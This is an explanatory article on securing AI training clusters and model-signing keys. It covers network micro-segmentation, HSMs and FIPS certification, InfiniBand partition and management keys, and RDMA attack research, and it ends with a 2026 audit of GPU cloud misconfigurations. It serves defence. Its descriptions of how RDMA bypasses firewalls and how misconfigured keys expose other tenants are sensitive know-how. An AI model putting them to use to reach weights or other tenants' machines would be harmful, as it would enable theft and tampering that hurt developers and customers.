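# Network Micro-Segmentation and Hardware Security Modules for AI Training Clusters and Model-Signing Keys

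## Background: model weights, network segments and keys held in hardware

Network micro-segmentation and hardware security modules are computer security controls that predate the present AI industry. Micro-segmentation divides a network into small groups of machines and sets rules for which may communicate with each other. A hardware security module, or HSM, is a tamper-resistant device that uses cryptographic keys on request and should never reveal them. AI developers can use both to help protect trained models from theft. A trained model is a set of files on a network that many people and programs use every day, and anyone who copies those files has the model.

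### What a training cluster holds

A training cluster is a group of servers, often thousands of them, whose graphics processing units (GPUs) work together on one model over fast network links. Its most valuable contents are the weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. During training, the cluster saves checkpoints, copies of the weights that engineers can use to restart a run after a failure, so one project leaves many near-complete versions of the model in storage. The cluster also stores the training data, the source code and the credentials (passwords, access tokens, cryptographic keys) that people and programs use to log in.

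*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, makes the case for guarding the weights first. Training reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who has such a model's weights can run it without the developer's restrictions or monitoring, for an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (words or parts of words). RAND counted at least one irreversible leak, and arguably two, of a model among the most capable of its time, citing press reports on a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024.

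These assets differ greatly in size. A frontier model's weights take up terabytes, while an engineer can memorize its architecture. Copying one terabyte over a link of 100 megabits per second takes about 22 hours, which gives a security team some chance of noticing. A cryptographic key is between 32 and a few thousand bytes long and can be copied in an instant. Limits on network traffic therefore help somewhat against the theft of weights but do almost nothing against the theft of a key, which is a good part of the reason for keeping keys in dedicated hardware.

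Model weights can also be tampered with or lost. A thief takes a copy and the owner keeps the original. Tampering changes the files, so customers run a model its developer never made, and it can happen without a leak. Loss means the owner can no longer use the files, perhaps because someone deleted them or because the key that decrypts them no longer exists. RAND's report covers only theft. A defence against one of these harms can make another more likely. For example, each spare copy of a key reduces the risk of loss but increases the risk of theft.

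### Lateral movement and micro-segmentation

Intruders rarely break directly into the machine they want. They use a stolen password or a flawed program to get into an ordinary computer, then work their way to others on the same network. This is called lateral movement, and its scope depends on how many machines can reach one another. Among 100 machines with no barriers between them, there are 100 × 99 ÷ 2 = 4,950 connected pairs. Splitting them into ten isolated groups of ten leaves 45 pairs in each group, or 450 in total. An intruder on any one machine can then try nine others instead of 99.

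The machines in a working cluster share services, so they cannot be completely isolated from one another. If the owner adds one login server that exchanges traffic with all 100 machines, the number of pairs that can communicate directly rises only to 550, but every machine is now at most two steps from every other through that server. The number of pairs is therefore only a rough guide to exposure, and the shared machines need the strictest rules.

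The main US reference for these designs is *Zero Trust Architecture* (2020), Special Publication 800-207 of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). "Zero trust" means that a machine's position inside the network is no reason to trust it. NIST compares the older arrangement to an airport, where passengers pass one checkpoint and are then all treated alike. The checkpoint cannot apply further controls beyond that point, so the area behind it should be as small as possible. NIST describes micro-segmentation as one way to do this. An organisation places a single resource, or a small group of related ones, on its own network segment behind a gateway. Software on the machines themselves can do the gateway's job or share it.

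The gateway is a policy enforcement point, a component that opens, monitors and closes connections. *Microsegmentation in Zero Trust* (2025), a planning guide from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), describes how an enforcement point works with a policy decision point, which holds the rules. When a user or program requests a resource, the enforcement point forwards the request with details of the requester and device. The decision point applies its rules, using other data such as the health of the device or recent threat reports, then records its decision and returns it. The enforcement point allows or blocks the connection, and the system can check again during the session.

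Older segmentation relied mainly on static rules about network addresses. Such a rule might let any machine in an address range read from the storage servers, so an intruder who took over one of those machines would gain the same access. The kind of rule that CISA recommends might let the data-loading program read only one dataset, from a healthy machine, while its job is running. The intruder would then also need that program's credentials. This makes an attack harder, but less so if the credentials are stored on the machine the intruder already controls.

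Where segmentation is enforced also matters. CISA notes that enforcing it on network devices such as routers and firewalls can make use of existing equipment, but these devices may have little information about the identities and applications behind the traffic. Agents on each machine have more of this information, but they must be installed and maintained everywhere, and an intruder with full control of a server may be able to switch its agent off. CISA advises designers to work out how an adversary could bypass a control, and to monitor any route they cannot block.

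Rules that are too tight can halt expensive work if they block a forgotten dependency. The GPUs in one training job must exchange data constantly, so a boundary can run around the job but hardly through it. CISA suggests first trying new rules in a permissive mode, which flags violations without blocking them. The agency presents micro-segmentation as an addition to other defences, not a substitute for them.

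### Hashes, keys and signatures

A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file of any length, from a one-line note to a terabyte of weights, into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single bit gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to construct two different files with the same hash, so anyone with a trustworthy copy of the hash can check whether a download is intact. A plain hash gives no protection if an attacker can replace both the file and the published hash.

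Symmetric encryption scrambles data with a secret key, and the same key unscrambles it. A key of 32 bytes can protect a whole training set, which shrinks the problem of guarding terabytes to that of guarding 32 bytes. (Large systems usually add a layer, called envelope encryption, in which a key held in an HSM encrypts the key that encrypts the data.)

Public-key cryptography uses a pair of keys. The owner keeps the private key secret and shares the public key, from which it is infeasible to work out the private key with today's computers. To sign a file, the owner's software hashes it and combines the hash with the private key. A recipient hashes the file again and uses the public key to check the signature against that hash. In model signing, the signed file is a list of the model's files and their hashes. A valid signature shows that someone able to use the private key signed exactly these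 bytes. It does not encrypt the files, and it does not show that the model is safe or that the key's rightful owner made the signature.

### Hardware security modules and FIPS 140-3

The simplest place to store a private key is in a file on a server's disk. Any administrator, backup program or intruder that can read the file can copy it, and the copy will work on any computer for as long as others trust the key. Protecting the file with a passphrase helps only partly, because the server must still load the decrypted key into memory to sign.

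The owner of a key generates it inside the HSM and marks it as non-exportable, so that it stays in the device. A program logs in to the HSM and sends it a hash to sign or encrypted material to decrypt, and the HSM returns the result. Because nobody can casually copy the key, owners have to plan backups. They typically transfer the key in encrypted form to a second HSM. Without a backup, the owner can lose the key permanently if the device fails.

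Buyers judge these devices largely by FIPS 140-3, the US government's standard for cryptographic modules. Its detailed requirements come from the international standard ISO/IEC 19790, according to NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Transition Effort*. Independent laboratories test each module, and NIST and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security review the results. The standard has four levels.

| Level | Physical protection | Who can operate the module |
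|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-grade parts; not applicable to pure software | No login required |
| 2 | Seals or coatings that show signs of tampering | Operators log in by role |
| 3 | Strong enclosure; opening a cover erases the keys | Operators log in as individuals |
| 4 | Sensors around the whole device that erase the keys on intrusion; protection against abnormal voltage and temperature | Individual login with more than one factor |

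A cryptographic module can be certified without containing any hardware. Thales, which makes HSMs, includes chips, plug-in cards, security appliances and software libraries in its list of modules. The Go Cryptographic Module, a software library, has a current FIPS 140-3 certificate from NIST at Level 1, with physical security marked as not applicable. A developer who wants a signing key to stay protected if a server is stolen needs to ask for the module type and the level.

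The certificate also has a narrow scope, as the 808bits blog post *FIPS 140-3 is not a security guarantee, and auditors know it* (2026) argues. Laboratories test one version of one module in one configuration. They don't test the application that calls the module, the rules on who may call it, or the handling of keys. The post cites a sales engineer at a major HSM vendor as saying that over 90 percent of customers who buy FIPS-enabled HSMs run them with FIPS mode off. This is one person's estimate, reported secondhand, but a buyer can check whether FIPS mode is on.

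Many HSMs now in service carry certificates under the previous version, FIPS 140-2. NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* scheduled all of these certificates to move to a "Historical" list after September 21, 2026, and *The FIPS 140-3 Deadline*, by the key-management software vendor Keyfactor, confirms that this happened. The active list also appears to have shrunk. NIST put it at over 1,000 modules in April, and a search of NIST's database in late November returned 771 certificates. US federal agencies may keep historical modules in existing systems but should not put them into new ones.

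Nothing inside an HSM changed on that date. Historical status affects purchasing, whereas revocation ends an agency's permission to use a module at all. The U.S. Election Assistance Commission's *Use of Historical Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 140-2 Cryptographic Modules* (2026), a memorandum for makers of voting systems, notes that manufacturers may be unable to restore active status without replacing the module. The commission will consider historical modules case by case in applications it receives before January 1, 2027, and will not accept them in later applications. The federal rules do not bind private AI developers as such, but they will affect a developer that sells to the government.

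The algorithms are changing too, because a sufficiently large quantum computer could derive private keys from the public keys in common use today and so forge signatures. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) describes NIST's plan for moving to replacements. Few certified products support them yet. Hurst (2026), in *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?*, found that 23 of 854 FIPS 140-3 records covered either of two main post-quantum algorithms, ML-KEM for establishing keys and ML-DSA for signatures. Only six of the 23 were HSMs, although by his figures all six could make the new signatures.

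### RAND's security levels

FIPS levels rate a single device. The scale used for how well a whole organisation protects its weights comes from the 2024 RAND report, which defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the attackers each should be able to stop. SL1 should stop amateurs, and SL2 should stop professional hackers looking for an easy target. SL3 adds criminal syndicates and insiders. SL4 should withstand routine operations by the world's most capable cyber forces, mainly those of states, and SL5 should withstand those forces' top-priority operations.

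RAND based the scale on written sources and interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. Its estimates of which attackers could carry out which attacks are rounded averages of opinion, and most of the experts commented on fewer than half of the attacks. The levels are best read as informed judgements about a continuum, and no measured threshold separates SL3 from SL4.

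In 2026 the scale is a template for further work, including a draft standard for SL5. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends it from weights to the techniques and know-how behind a model. The paper identifies 44 ways of stealing such knowledge and proposes five matching levels, with network segmentation introduced at the third. The framework describes the protection that a given insight probably needs against a given attacker, and leaves each developer to decide which insights warrant it.

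### Copied keys and misused keys

An HSM can stop an intruder from copying a key without stopping the intruder from using it. Suppose a developer keeps its model-signing key in a Level 3 HSM and allows one release server to request signatures. An intruder takes over that server, alters a model and submits its hash. Because the login is valid and the request is well formed, the HSM returns a genuine signature, and every customer's software will accept the altered model. Similarly, an intruder who controls a program allowed to request decryption can have the HSM decrypt a dataset and then copy the contents, even though the key never leaves the HSM.

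The HSM still makes the attack much easier to contain. An intruder who can only send signing requests needs continued access, and can make no new forgeries once the developer cuts off the release server. If the logs are intact, they also show what the HSM signed. An intruder who has copied the key can keep signing from anywhere, without leaving the developer any record, until every customer's software stops trusting that key. The developer's legitimate signatures may then fail too.

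Protection against misuse has to come from rules around the HSM, such as requiring a second person's approval for each release, capping the number of requests, or allowing only the release server to reach the HSM over the network. The last of these is micro-segmentation, which can leave an intruder only one machine, instead of thousands, from which to request a signature. Preventing misuse of the key then depends on that server and the people who can log in to it. The weights are even more exposed because GPUs compute on them in decrypted form. An intruder who reaches a machine where the weights are in use may be able to copy them without sending the HSM any requests.

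## How an NVIDIA GPU cluster keeps its tenants apart

AI developers often train models on shared clusters. A cloud company may rent one cluster to several customers, and a developer with its own cluster usually has several teams running jobs on it. Each customer or team is a tenant, and no tenant should be able to see another's traffic, data or models. NVIDIA, the main supplier of GPUs for AI, also makes network cards and switches for these clusters, and its manuals describe how an operator can divide a cluster among tenants.

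Tenants in these designs usually rent "bare metal", which means whole servers with none of the cloud company's software between the tenant and the hardware. The tenant's administrators have root access (full control of the operating system), so they, or an intruder with the same access, could switch off any rule that runs as software on the server. The rules that separate tenants therefore have to run in network cards and switches that the tenant cannot reconfigure.

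Each server connects to several networks, and each network marks its boundaries differently. NVIDIA's *Network Isolation*, a page in the manual for its server-provisioning software NICo, lists the mechanisms, which NICo sets up when it hands a server to a tenant. For a tenant called Alpha, they look like this:

| Network | Main use | What marks Alpha's boundary | What applies the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
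| Front-end Ethernet | Users, shared storage, the internet | A separate routing table, a VXLAN number and security groups | A DPU in each server |
| Back-end InfiniBand | Traffic between GPUs in different servers | A partition key | Network cards and switches |
| NVLink | Traffic between GPUs in one server or rack | A list of GPUs | The NVLink hardware |
| Management Ethernet | The operator's control of the hardware | Alpha has no access | DPUs and switches |

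### Front-end, storage, management and NVLink

The front-end network links the cluster to its users and the outside world. In NVIDIA's design, each server connects to it through a data processing unit (DPU), a network card with its own processor. Every DPU that serves Alpha holds a routing table for Alpha alone. When one of Alpha's servers sends a packet, the DPU looks up the destination in that table. It then uses a technique called VXLAN to wrap the packet in a second one, which carries a number that identifies Alpha's network. The receiving DPU reads the number, removes the wrapping and delivers the original packet.

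Another tenant, Beta, can use the same internal addresses as Alpha, because its packets carry a different number and the DPUs look up their destinations in a different table. If Alpha's table has no route to Beta's servers, Alpha's packets cannot reach them. Security groups add firewall rules for smaller groups of machines within a tenant's network. The operator can connect two tenants by letting their tables exchange routes, so an error in that setting could join networks that should be separate.

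Storage is less cleanly divided. Alpha's servers have their own solid-state drives, but its checkpoints and training data will often sit on larger systems that many tenants share. *Multi-Tenancy In AI Clouds* (2026), a white paper from Netris, which sells network-automation software, describes a common arrangement. The operator gives the storage its own network, connects each tenant's network to it, and lets only listed address ranges across. Alpha and Beta can then both reach the storage, but neither has a route to the other. The storage system itself has to keep Beta out of Alpha's files, because the network lets both tenants reach it.

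The management network connects to each server's baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that the operator can use to restart the server or reinstall its software. An intruder who reached these controllers could undo most of the other protections. NVIDIA's design gives tenants no access to them, and the DPUs block tenant traffic to the management networks. According to Netris, some operators build a physically separate management network, while others run it as an isolated network on the front-end switches. If the switches are shared, a mistake in the front-end configuration can also expose the management network.

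NVLink is NVIDIA's direct connection between GPUs. It once connected GPUs only within a server but now joins all 72 GPUs in an NVL72 rack. A controller assigns GPUs to partitions, and NICo dedicates each NVLink domain to one tenant. Some experimental evidence supports not sharing these links. *NVBleed* (2025) describes an attack across two virtual machines that used information leaking through NVLink to identify the 3D character the victim's GPU was drawing. This reveals far less than copying weights would, and the attacker must share the victim's links.

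### Why a host firewall misses RDMA

GPUs in different servers constantly exchange data over the back-end network. This traffic uses remote direct memory access (RDMA), in which a network card reads or writes another machine's memory without involving that machine's operating system.

A program first registers a region of memory with its network card, which issues a number for that region called the remote key, or R_Key. The program sends the R_Key and the memory address to its partner, and both sides open a connection on their cards. The partner's card can then send a request to write bytes at a given address, with the R_Key attached. The receiving card checks the key and writes the bytes directly into memory.

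A host firewall inspects packets as they pass through the operating system's network software. RDMA data bypasses that software, so the firewall can't inspect it. *RoCE BALBOA* (2025) notes that bypassing the operating system also bypasses every access control in it. A server whose firewall blocks all incoming connections might still accept RDMA writes from a neighbour. Xing, Hsu and colleagues therefore built the defences in *Bedrock* into programmable switches. InfiniBand, a fast network originally for supercomputers and the one RDMA usually runs on, has its own checks in both network cards and switches.

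### The partition key, bit by bit

Every InfiniBand data packet carries a 16-bit partition key, or P_Key, and every port has a table of the keys it may use. According to NVIDIA's security guide for InfiniBand, the lower 15 bits identify the partition, which allows 32,768 values, and the top bit is 1 for full membership and 0 for limited. Two ports may communicate if their lower 15 bits match and at least one of them is a full member.

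Suppose the operator assigns Alpha the partition 0x101 (257 in decimal). A full member's key is then 0x8101, or 1000 0001 0000 0001 in binary. A limited member's key is 0x0101, or 0000 0001 0000 0001. Beta has the partition 0x102.

| Sender's key | Receiver's key | Same lower 15 bits? | At least one full member? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0x8101 | 0x8101 | Yes | Yes | Delivered |
| 0x0101 | 0x8101 | Yes | Yes | Delivered |
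| 0x0101 | 0x0101 | Yes | No | Dropped |
| 0x8101 | 0x8102 | No | Yes | Dropped |

Limited membership lets many machines use one service without reaching each other through it. The most important case is the default partition, to which every port belongs so that the network's controller can reach it. The lower 15 bits of its key are all ones, so the key is 0xFFFF for full members and 0x7FFF for limited ones. If the controller is a full member and the tenants' ports are limited members, Alpha and Beta can each reach only the controller over this partition. If the operator leaves the tenants' ports as full members, Alpha and Beta can communicate over the default partition despite their separate keys.

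NVIDIA tells operators to make all end nodes limited members of the default partition, and NICo raises a security alert when it finds one that is not. A 2026 audit of 25 GPU clouds found misconfigured keys.

### Who assigns the keys

A program called the subnet manager configures every card and switch on an InfiniBand network, including their tables of partition keys. Software on a tenant's server can choose an entry from its port's table but cannot add one.

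NVIDIA's *InfiniBand Partitioning* describes how this works in NICo. Alpha requests a partition, and NICo picks a free key from a pool. Alpha then attaches its servers' ports to the partition. Every 60 seconds by default, a background program compares these assignments with the actual state of the network, adds any missing ports and removes any that no longer belong. An unauthorised change could therefore last about a minute. When Alpha gives up a server, NICo withholds it from other tenants until the old keys are gone.

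The card and the switch next to it can both check the keys. Oracle, which rents out bare-metal InfiniBand clusters, uses both checks. Its tenants have root access to the cards, but the cards accept only firmware with a valid signature, so a tenant cannot install a version that skips the check. The switch checks packets when they arrive from a server and again when they leave for a server.

The subnet manager recognises a card by its GUID, a 64-bit hardware identifier, but Oracle's engineers found that a tenant with root access could change it. When two cards present the same GUID, the subnet manager may shut out both, including the legitimate one. Oracle records each card's GUID at the rack factory and gives the subnet manager a map of which card belongs at which switch port. A card with the wrong GUID then loses only its own connection. NVIDIA recommends the same kind of map where the operator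 does not trust the cards.

Partition keys do not apply to the packets the subnet manager uses to configure the network. A tenant who could forge those packets might rewrite the key tables. The management key, or M_Key, is meant to prevent this. It is a 64-bit number that the subnet manager stores in each device, and the device rejects configuration changes that don't include it.

How well the M_Key protects a device depends on the settings. At the lowest protection level, a device that receives a request for its port information includes its own M_Key in the reply. At the next level it returns a zero in place of the key, and at the two highest it refuses every command that lacks the key. If a device reports receiving a wrong key and the subnet manager doesn't answer within the lease period, the protection lapses so that a replacement manager can take over, unless the operator has made the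 lease infinite. Oracle gives every device a different key and changes the keys daily. It also has the card's firmware block all subnet management packets from the tenant's server, which still helps when the subnet manager is down.

The SA_Key protects the subnet administrator, a directory service that runs beside the subnet manager and provides information about routes, services and groups. Sensitive requests, such as changing or deleting a record, require the key. Without this protection, a tenant could tamper with the directory or use it to map the cluster. Oracle also limits how many requests each server may send, since a flood of them could disable the service.

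### Labels and encryption

When NVIDIA announced a one-click set-up for these controls, it described tenants as "cryptographically and logically separated at the hardware level". "Logically" is fair, but "cryptographically" is wrong as a description of partition keys, which are labels in packet headers. Beta cannot read Alpha's packets because the switches do not deliver them, and anyone who does receive one can read it without a decryption key.

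NVIDIA's other material contradicts the claim. Its security guide describes InfiniBand keys as access tokens with no role in cryptographic operations, and an NVIDIA blog post says "These keys don't encrypt data". Cryptography does protect some surrounding components, such as the signed firmware in Oracle's cards. The most secure of the one-click profiles also generates its management keys from random seeds, which makes the keys hard to guess but does not encrypt the tenants' data.

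The distinction matters most after a mistake, such as an operator putting one of Beta's ports in Alpha's partition. Beta can then exchange packets with Alpha's servers. If Alpha's cards encrypted their traffic, Beta could not read the packets it received, and Alpha's cards would reject anything Beta sent, unless the same mistake had also given Beta the encryption key. Encryption would also stop someone who tapped a cable from reading the traffic, which a partition key cannot do.

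### Attacks on RDMA

Researchers at ETH Zurich did much of the early work on how access tokens fail. In 2020, Taranov, Rothenberger and colleagues pointed out that a token in each message offers only weak protection, because an eavesdropper can read it. *ReDMArk* (Rothenberger, Taranov and colleagues, 2021) described attacks on RDMA from other machines and from inside the network. Taranov and Rothenberger's accompanying code lists ten weaknesses and six attacks. The R_Keys were not random enough, connection numbers rose in sequence, and successive memory regions had neighbouring addresses. An attacker who guessed the right values could impersonate a trusted machine, inject packets into its connections or gain unauthorised access to memory.

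Their injection tool needed administrator rights and worked only on RoCE, the version of RDMA that runs over Ethernet, not on InfiniBand. In *NeVerMore*, Taranov, Rothenberger and colleagues (2022) overcame both limits for an attacker on the same machine as the victim. An RDMA packet contains the number of its destination connection but not of its source connection, and none of the cards they tested checked whether a second program had opened a connection to the same destination. An ordinary user could therefore set up a near-copy of someone else's connection, and the machine at the other end could not distinguish the packets.

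The attacker still had to work out the victim's 24-bit connection number and the current packet count. The connection number was easy to work out because the cards issued numbers in order from a fixed starting point after every reboot. Taranov and colleagues used the technique against networked storage, where an ordinary user gained direct access to the blocks of a remote drive. File permissions did not prevent this because the attack worked beneath the file system. Encrypting the link with IPsec, a standard protocol for protecting internet traffic, did not stop the attack because the forged packets went through the same encrypted channel as the genuine ones.

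These results matter less between customers on bare metal. The 2022 injection works only if the attacker and victim share a physical network card without virtualization to separate them. If Alpha rents the whole server, only Alpha's users share its card. Attacks from other machines must cross the partition boundary, where a correctly configured switch will drop packets from a port outside the partition. The threat is more serious where an operator divides servers among customers, or where many employees of one company can run programs on the same machine. The tested cards are also some years old, and manufacturers may have changed how they assign these numbers.

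Several later papers deal with tenants who slow each other down. *Noisy Neighbor* (2025) showed how one container, an isolated package of software, could slow others on the same network card by exhausting the card's caches and processing units. *MTRDMA* (2026) limits how many connections and memory regions each tenant can create, which cut the victim's performance loss under such an attack from 94.5 percent to 0.08 percent. These attacks can delay a training run, but they do not reveal the model's weights.

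Theft is a greater concern with shared storage. *An RDMA-First Object Storage System with SmartNIC Offload* (2025) warns that a leaked R_Key could let one tenant copy another's data at high speed without any software check. The paper proposes running the storage client on a DPU, away from the tenant's operating system, and issuing short-lived keys that each cover a limited region.

### What encryption on the network costs

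MACsec encrypts cluster traffic one cable at a time, so a tap on the cable reveals nothing useful, but the switches at each end handle the data unencrypted. IPsec can protect traffic all the way from one server to another, but it has been slow. *Securing High-Performance Data Transfers* (2026) rules it out for RDMA because of its overhead and instead runs the encryption in programmable switches. That overhead may matter less as network cards improve. NVIDIA's slides in Hot Chips' *ConnectX-8 800G SuperNIC* (2025) list network encryption at full line rate among the card's features.

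Storing keys is also a problem in large clusters. If each pair of cards in a group of 10,000 has its own key, every card must store 9,999 keys. PSP, a protocol Google released in 2022, reduces the number of stored keys by letting a card calculate them as needed from a master key and details of the connection. *EESP Stateless Encryption* (2026), a draft from the internet standards body IETF, applies a similar idea to large computing jobs.

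*Ultra Ethernet's Design Principles and Architectural Innovations* (Hoefler, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) describes the optional encryption in Ultra Ethernet, an open standard for AI and scientific computing networks. A management service places a group of endpoints in a secure domain, which can match a single job, and gives them all the same key. The network cards encrypt each packet with AES, a standard cipher, using 256-bit keys, and add a 16-byte tag that exposes any alteration. The tag adds about 0.4 percent to a packet with 4,096 bytes of data.

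Managing the keys is the larger burden. The standard limits one key to between 2<sup>27</sup> and 2<sup>34.5</sup> packets, depending on the security assumptions. A card that sends 4,096-byte packets at 400 gigabits per second would reach the lower limit in about 11 seconds and the upper one in about 33 minutes. The system therefore has to replace keys without interrupting the job, or have the cards derive new ones automatically. It must also never use the same counter value for two packets under one key, because that would undermine the cipher.

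Because all members share the domain's key, an intruder who extracted it from one member could read the whole group's traffic. Giving each job its own domain limits that damage better than using one domain for the whole cluster. The encryption ends at the network card, so it does not protect weights in a server's memory. Existing InfiniBand clusters cannot simply switch on this encryption, and Semiconductor Engineering's *Network Security For AI/HPC* predicts that Ultra Ethernet and RoCE will coexist for some time.

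### Taking control of the card away from the server

A DPU is a good place for network rules only if the server's administrator cannot change them. Netris lists three modes for NVIDIA's BlueField DPUs. In NIC mode, the DPU behaves like an ordinary network card. In DPU mode, its own processor controls traffic before it reaches the server, but an administrator with root access to the server can still reach some of the DPU's management functions. This host-trusted arrangement suits a company that controls both the server and the card.

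Zero-trust mode blocks access to those functions, and the operator manages the DPU over a separate network. A cloud company that gives its tenants root access needs this mode, because otherwise a tenant might alter the routing tables and firewall rules meant to contain it. Within a single company, the mode can also stop an intruder on a training server from opening new routes.

Until recently, DPUs of this kind controlled only the front-end network. The back-end network used separate cards in the server, which software on the server helped configure. In January 2026, NVIDIA announced BlueField Astra for its Vera Rubin NVL72 systems. With Astra, a BlueField-4 DPU has a dedicated connection to each of the server's back-end cards and configures them itself. The tenant's programs can send data through those cards but cannot see or change their settings.

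Astra should stop an intruder from changing the network rules, but the intruder can still use every connection the rules permit. In a training job, that includes RDMA to the other servers in the job, so NVIDIA's claim that Astra prevents lateral movement is too strong. Astra also puts both networks under the control of one device, so a flaw in the DPU's software would have wider consequences than before.

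### Kubernetes and its blind spot

Many operators run their programs with Kubernetes, software that schedules containers across a cluster in groups called pods. Kubernetes has its own network policies, which limit the connections that pods can accept and open. In an example from Kubernetes, a database accepts connections on one port only from a few sources, and can open connections only to one range of addresses. Administrators usually start with a default-deny policy, then allow the connections each program needs.

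The documentation for OKD, an open-source version of Kubernetes, gives a short default-deny policy that selects every pod and lists no permitted sources, which blocks incoming traffic but not outgoing traffic. A thief who has reached the weights still needs to send them out, so a developer would want a default-deny rule for outgoing traffic too. The documentation also warns that these policies have no effect on pods that use the server's own network connection instead of a separate one.

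RDMA bypasses Kubernetes network policies, as it does a host firewall, because the usual implementations apply the rules in the server's network software, which RDMA data does not pass through. A policy can block a pod's ordinary connections while its RDMA connections stay open to every port in the same partition. An administrator who checks only the policies could wrongly conclude that the pod is isolated.

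A DPU could apply the rules to RDMA too, but existing policies require it to track every connection, and RDMA traffic can overwhelm the DPU. An undated ticket in Red Hat's issue tracker proposes simpler policies that examine each packet on its own. The ticket lists the feature as unsupported and none of the work as complete. Until such policies are in general use, operators need the partition key or its Ethernet equivalent to contain RDMA traffic.

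### Customers, jobs and staff

Most of these controls separate Alpha from Beta but do little to separate the people and programs within Alpha. Cisco gives the example of a customer running two training jobs on different GPUs. Both jobs belong to the same tenant, so an Ethernet network with the usual VXLAN boundaries allows traffic between them. Cisco is working on a way to attach a job number to each packet and have the switches check it, but describes this as a future direction, not a product.

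Other networks can already isolate traffic more finely. On InfiniBand, an operator can make a partition as small as it likes, and NVIDIA's instructions for NICo suggest that tenants typically create one for each workload. But InfiniBand partitions apply to ports, so two jobs that share a server's network port also share its partition. SemiAnalysis' *The New AI Networks* explains that Ultra Ethernet assigns each endpoint to one job and lets it communicate only with endpoints in that job.

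A developer with its own cluster may not get even partition isolation unless it asks for it. NVIDIA's one-click set-up offers this isolation in its two profiles for multi-tenant clouds, while the profile for single-tenant clusters has a basic configuration. An AI company with hundreds of researchers on one cluster could count as a single tenant, even though some of its own staff may be among the people it most needs to keep away from its weights.

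Separating jobs on the network does not control what each member of staff can do. A partition key identifies a port and a VXLAN number identifies a network, but neither shows who started a program. If a researcher can run a job in the partition that reaches the checkpoint store, the network will carry that job's requests even if the researcher's work doesn't require the checkpoints. The developer has to control access through the scheduler, which decides who can run jobs where, and through storage permissions. The draft Security Level 5 standard goes further and places the weights in enclaves with their own rules.

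## An audit of 25 GPU clouds in 2026

The best evidence of how well operators set up these controls comes from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that rates companies renting out GPUs. Between April and July 2026, it tested 32 clusters from 25 neoclouds, cloud companies that specialise in GPUs. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, August 30, 2026) reports the results. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all rent from neoclouds, so these clusters may hold some of the most valuable model weights.

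The testers had the same access as an ordinary customer. They looked only for outdated software and settings that went against published advice, not for new flaws. Some of the flaws they found had been public for over three years. They also interviewed providers and customers about parts of the design that a tenant cannot see. They used two of their own accounts to show that one tenant could run code on another's machines.

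The auditors reported every finding to the affected provider and allowed 90 days for a fix. By publication, they had either checked each fix themselves or received the provider's written confirmation. When a provider was slow or hostile, they sometimes told its customers and investors too.

The mildest findings exposed metadata, such as the names of other customers and their machines. Others let a tenant read another tenant's data, and the worst let a tenant run code on another tenant's machines. Metadata mainly helps an intruder decide where to look, but someone who can run code with full control of a machine can copy any weights in use there.

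### 532 hostnames on the InfiniBand network

Two of the findings concern InfiniBand partition keys, in which the top bit marks full or limited membership. The article gives four values:

| Value | Binary | Top bit | Partition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0xa601 | 1010 0110 0000 0001 | 1 (full) | 0x2601 |
| 0xffff | 1111 1111 1111 1111 | 1 (full) | 0x7fff, the default |
| 0x7001 | 0111 0000 0000 0001 | 0 (limited, if this is a complete key) | 0x7001 |
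| 0x7fff | 0111 1111 1111 1111 | 0 (limited, if this is a complete key) | 0x7fff, the default |

One provider had created a private partition for its tenant, with the key 0xa601, but had left the default key, 0xffff, active. The tenant was therefore still a full member of the default partition and was not isolated from anyone.

The testers used a standard diagnostic tool to query the subnet administrator, the network's directory service. The query exposed metadata, returning 532 hostnames and endpoints that included the names of other customers, and the testers stopped there. The default partition might also have carried packets to those machines, but reading their memory by RDMA would still have required a valid R_Key.

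An operator can easily make this mistake by creating tenant partitions and leaving the default one unchanged. NVIDIA recommends limited membership, which would have replaced the tenant's 0xffff with 0x7fff and let the tenant reach only the network's controller. Nanos and colleagues instead told the provider to delete the default key and change the SA_Key, which protects the directory.

The SA_Key matters because even a limited member can send requests to the directory. According to the manual for UFM, NVIDIA's network-management software, the directory treats requests with the right key as trusted and those with a zero key as untrusted, and drops those with a wrong key. An optional setting, the enhanced trust model, restricts what untrusted requests can access. Changing the SA_Key without turning on this setting may therefore leave some lookups open to every tenant.

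### Eighty visible nodes and four that could not connect

On another provider's cluster, the testers' four servers belonged to an isolated partition, 0x7001, and to the default partition, 0x7fff. The servers could not ping one another over InfiniBand, but diagnostic tools listed 80 nodes on the network.

The article describes both memberships as full. If that is correct, the values are bare partition numbers, and the complete keys would be 0xf001 and 0xffff. If the values are instead complete keys, the servers were limited members of both partitions. Two limited members cannot communicate with each other, which would explain the failed pings. The article offers no other explanation.

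The 80 nodes may have been visible mainly because the provider had not set an M_Key, rather than because of the partition error. Discovery tools use management packets, which are controlled by the M_Key, not by partition keys. With an M_Key set at the protection level NVIDIA recommends, the devices would have refused requests that lacked the key. A missing M_Key can also let others change the network's settings, though the testers do not report trying to do so.

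The provider said it had not finished commissioning the cluster and had left out the M_Key in its rush to hand over the machines. The cluster's servers also had no active firewall, and a single login key belonging to the provider gave root access to all of them. Anyone who stole that key could have taken over every server without touching the InfiniBand settings.

### A shared Kubernetes cluster

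In the most serious case, a provider used the open-source program vCluster to give each tenant what looked like its own Kubernetes cluster. But the tenants shared servers and parts of the control plane, the programs that decide what runs where. From one tenant's account, the testers could see the names of other tenants' workspaces and details of the physical servers.

This metadata prompted them to look further, and they found that all the software on the cluster was more than two years out of date. The provider had not properly enforced a default-deny network policy. Anyone on the internet could reach the kubelet, an agent that starts and stops containers on each server.

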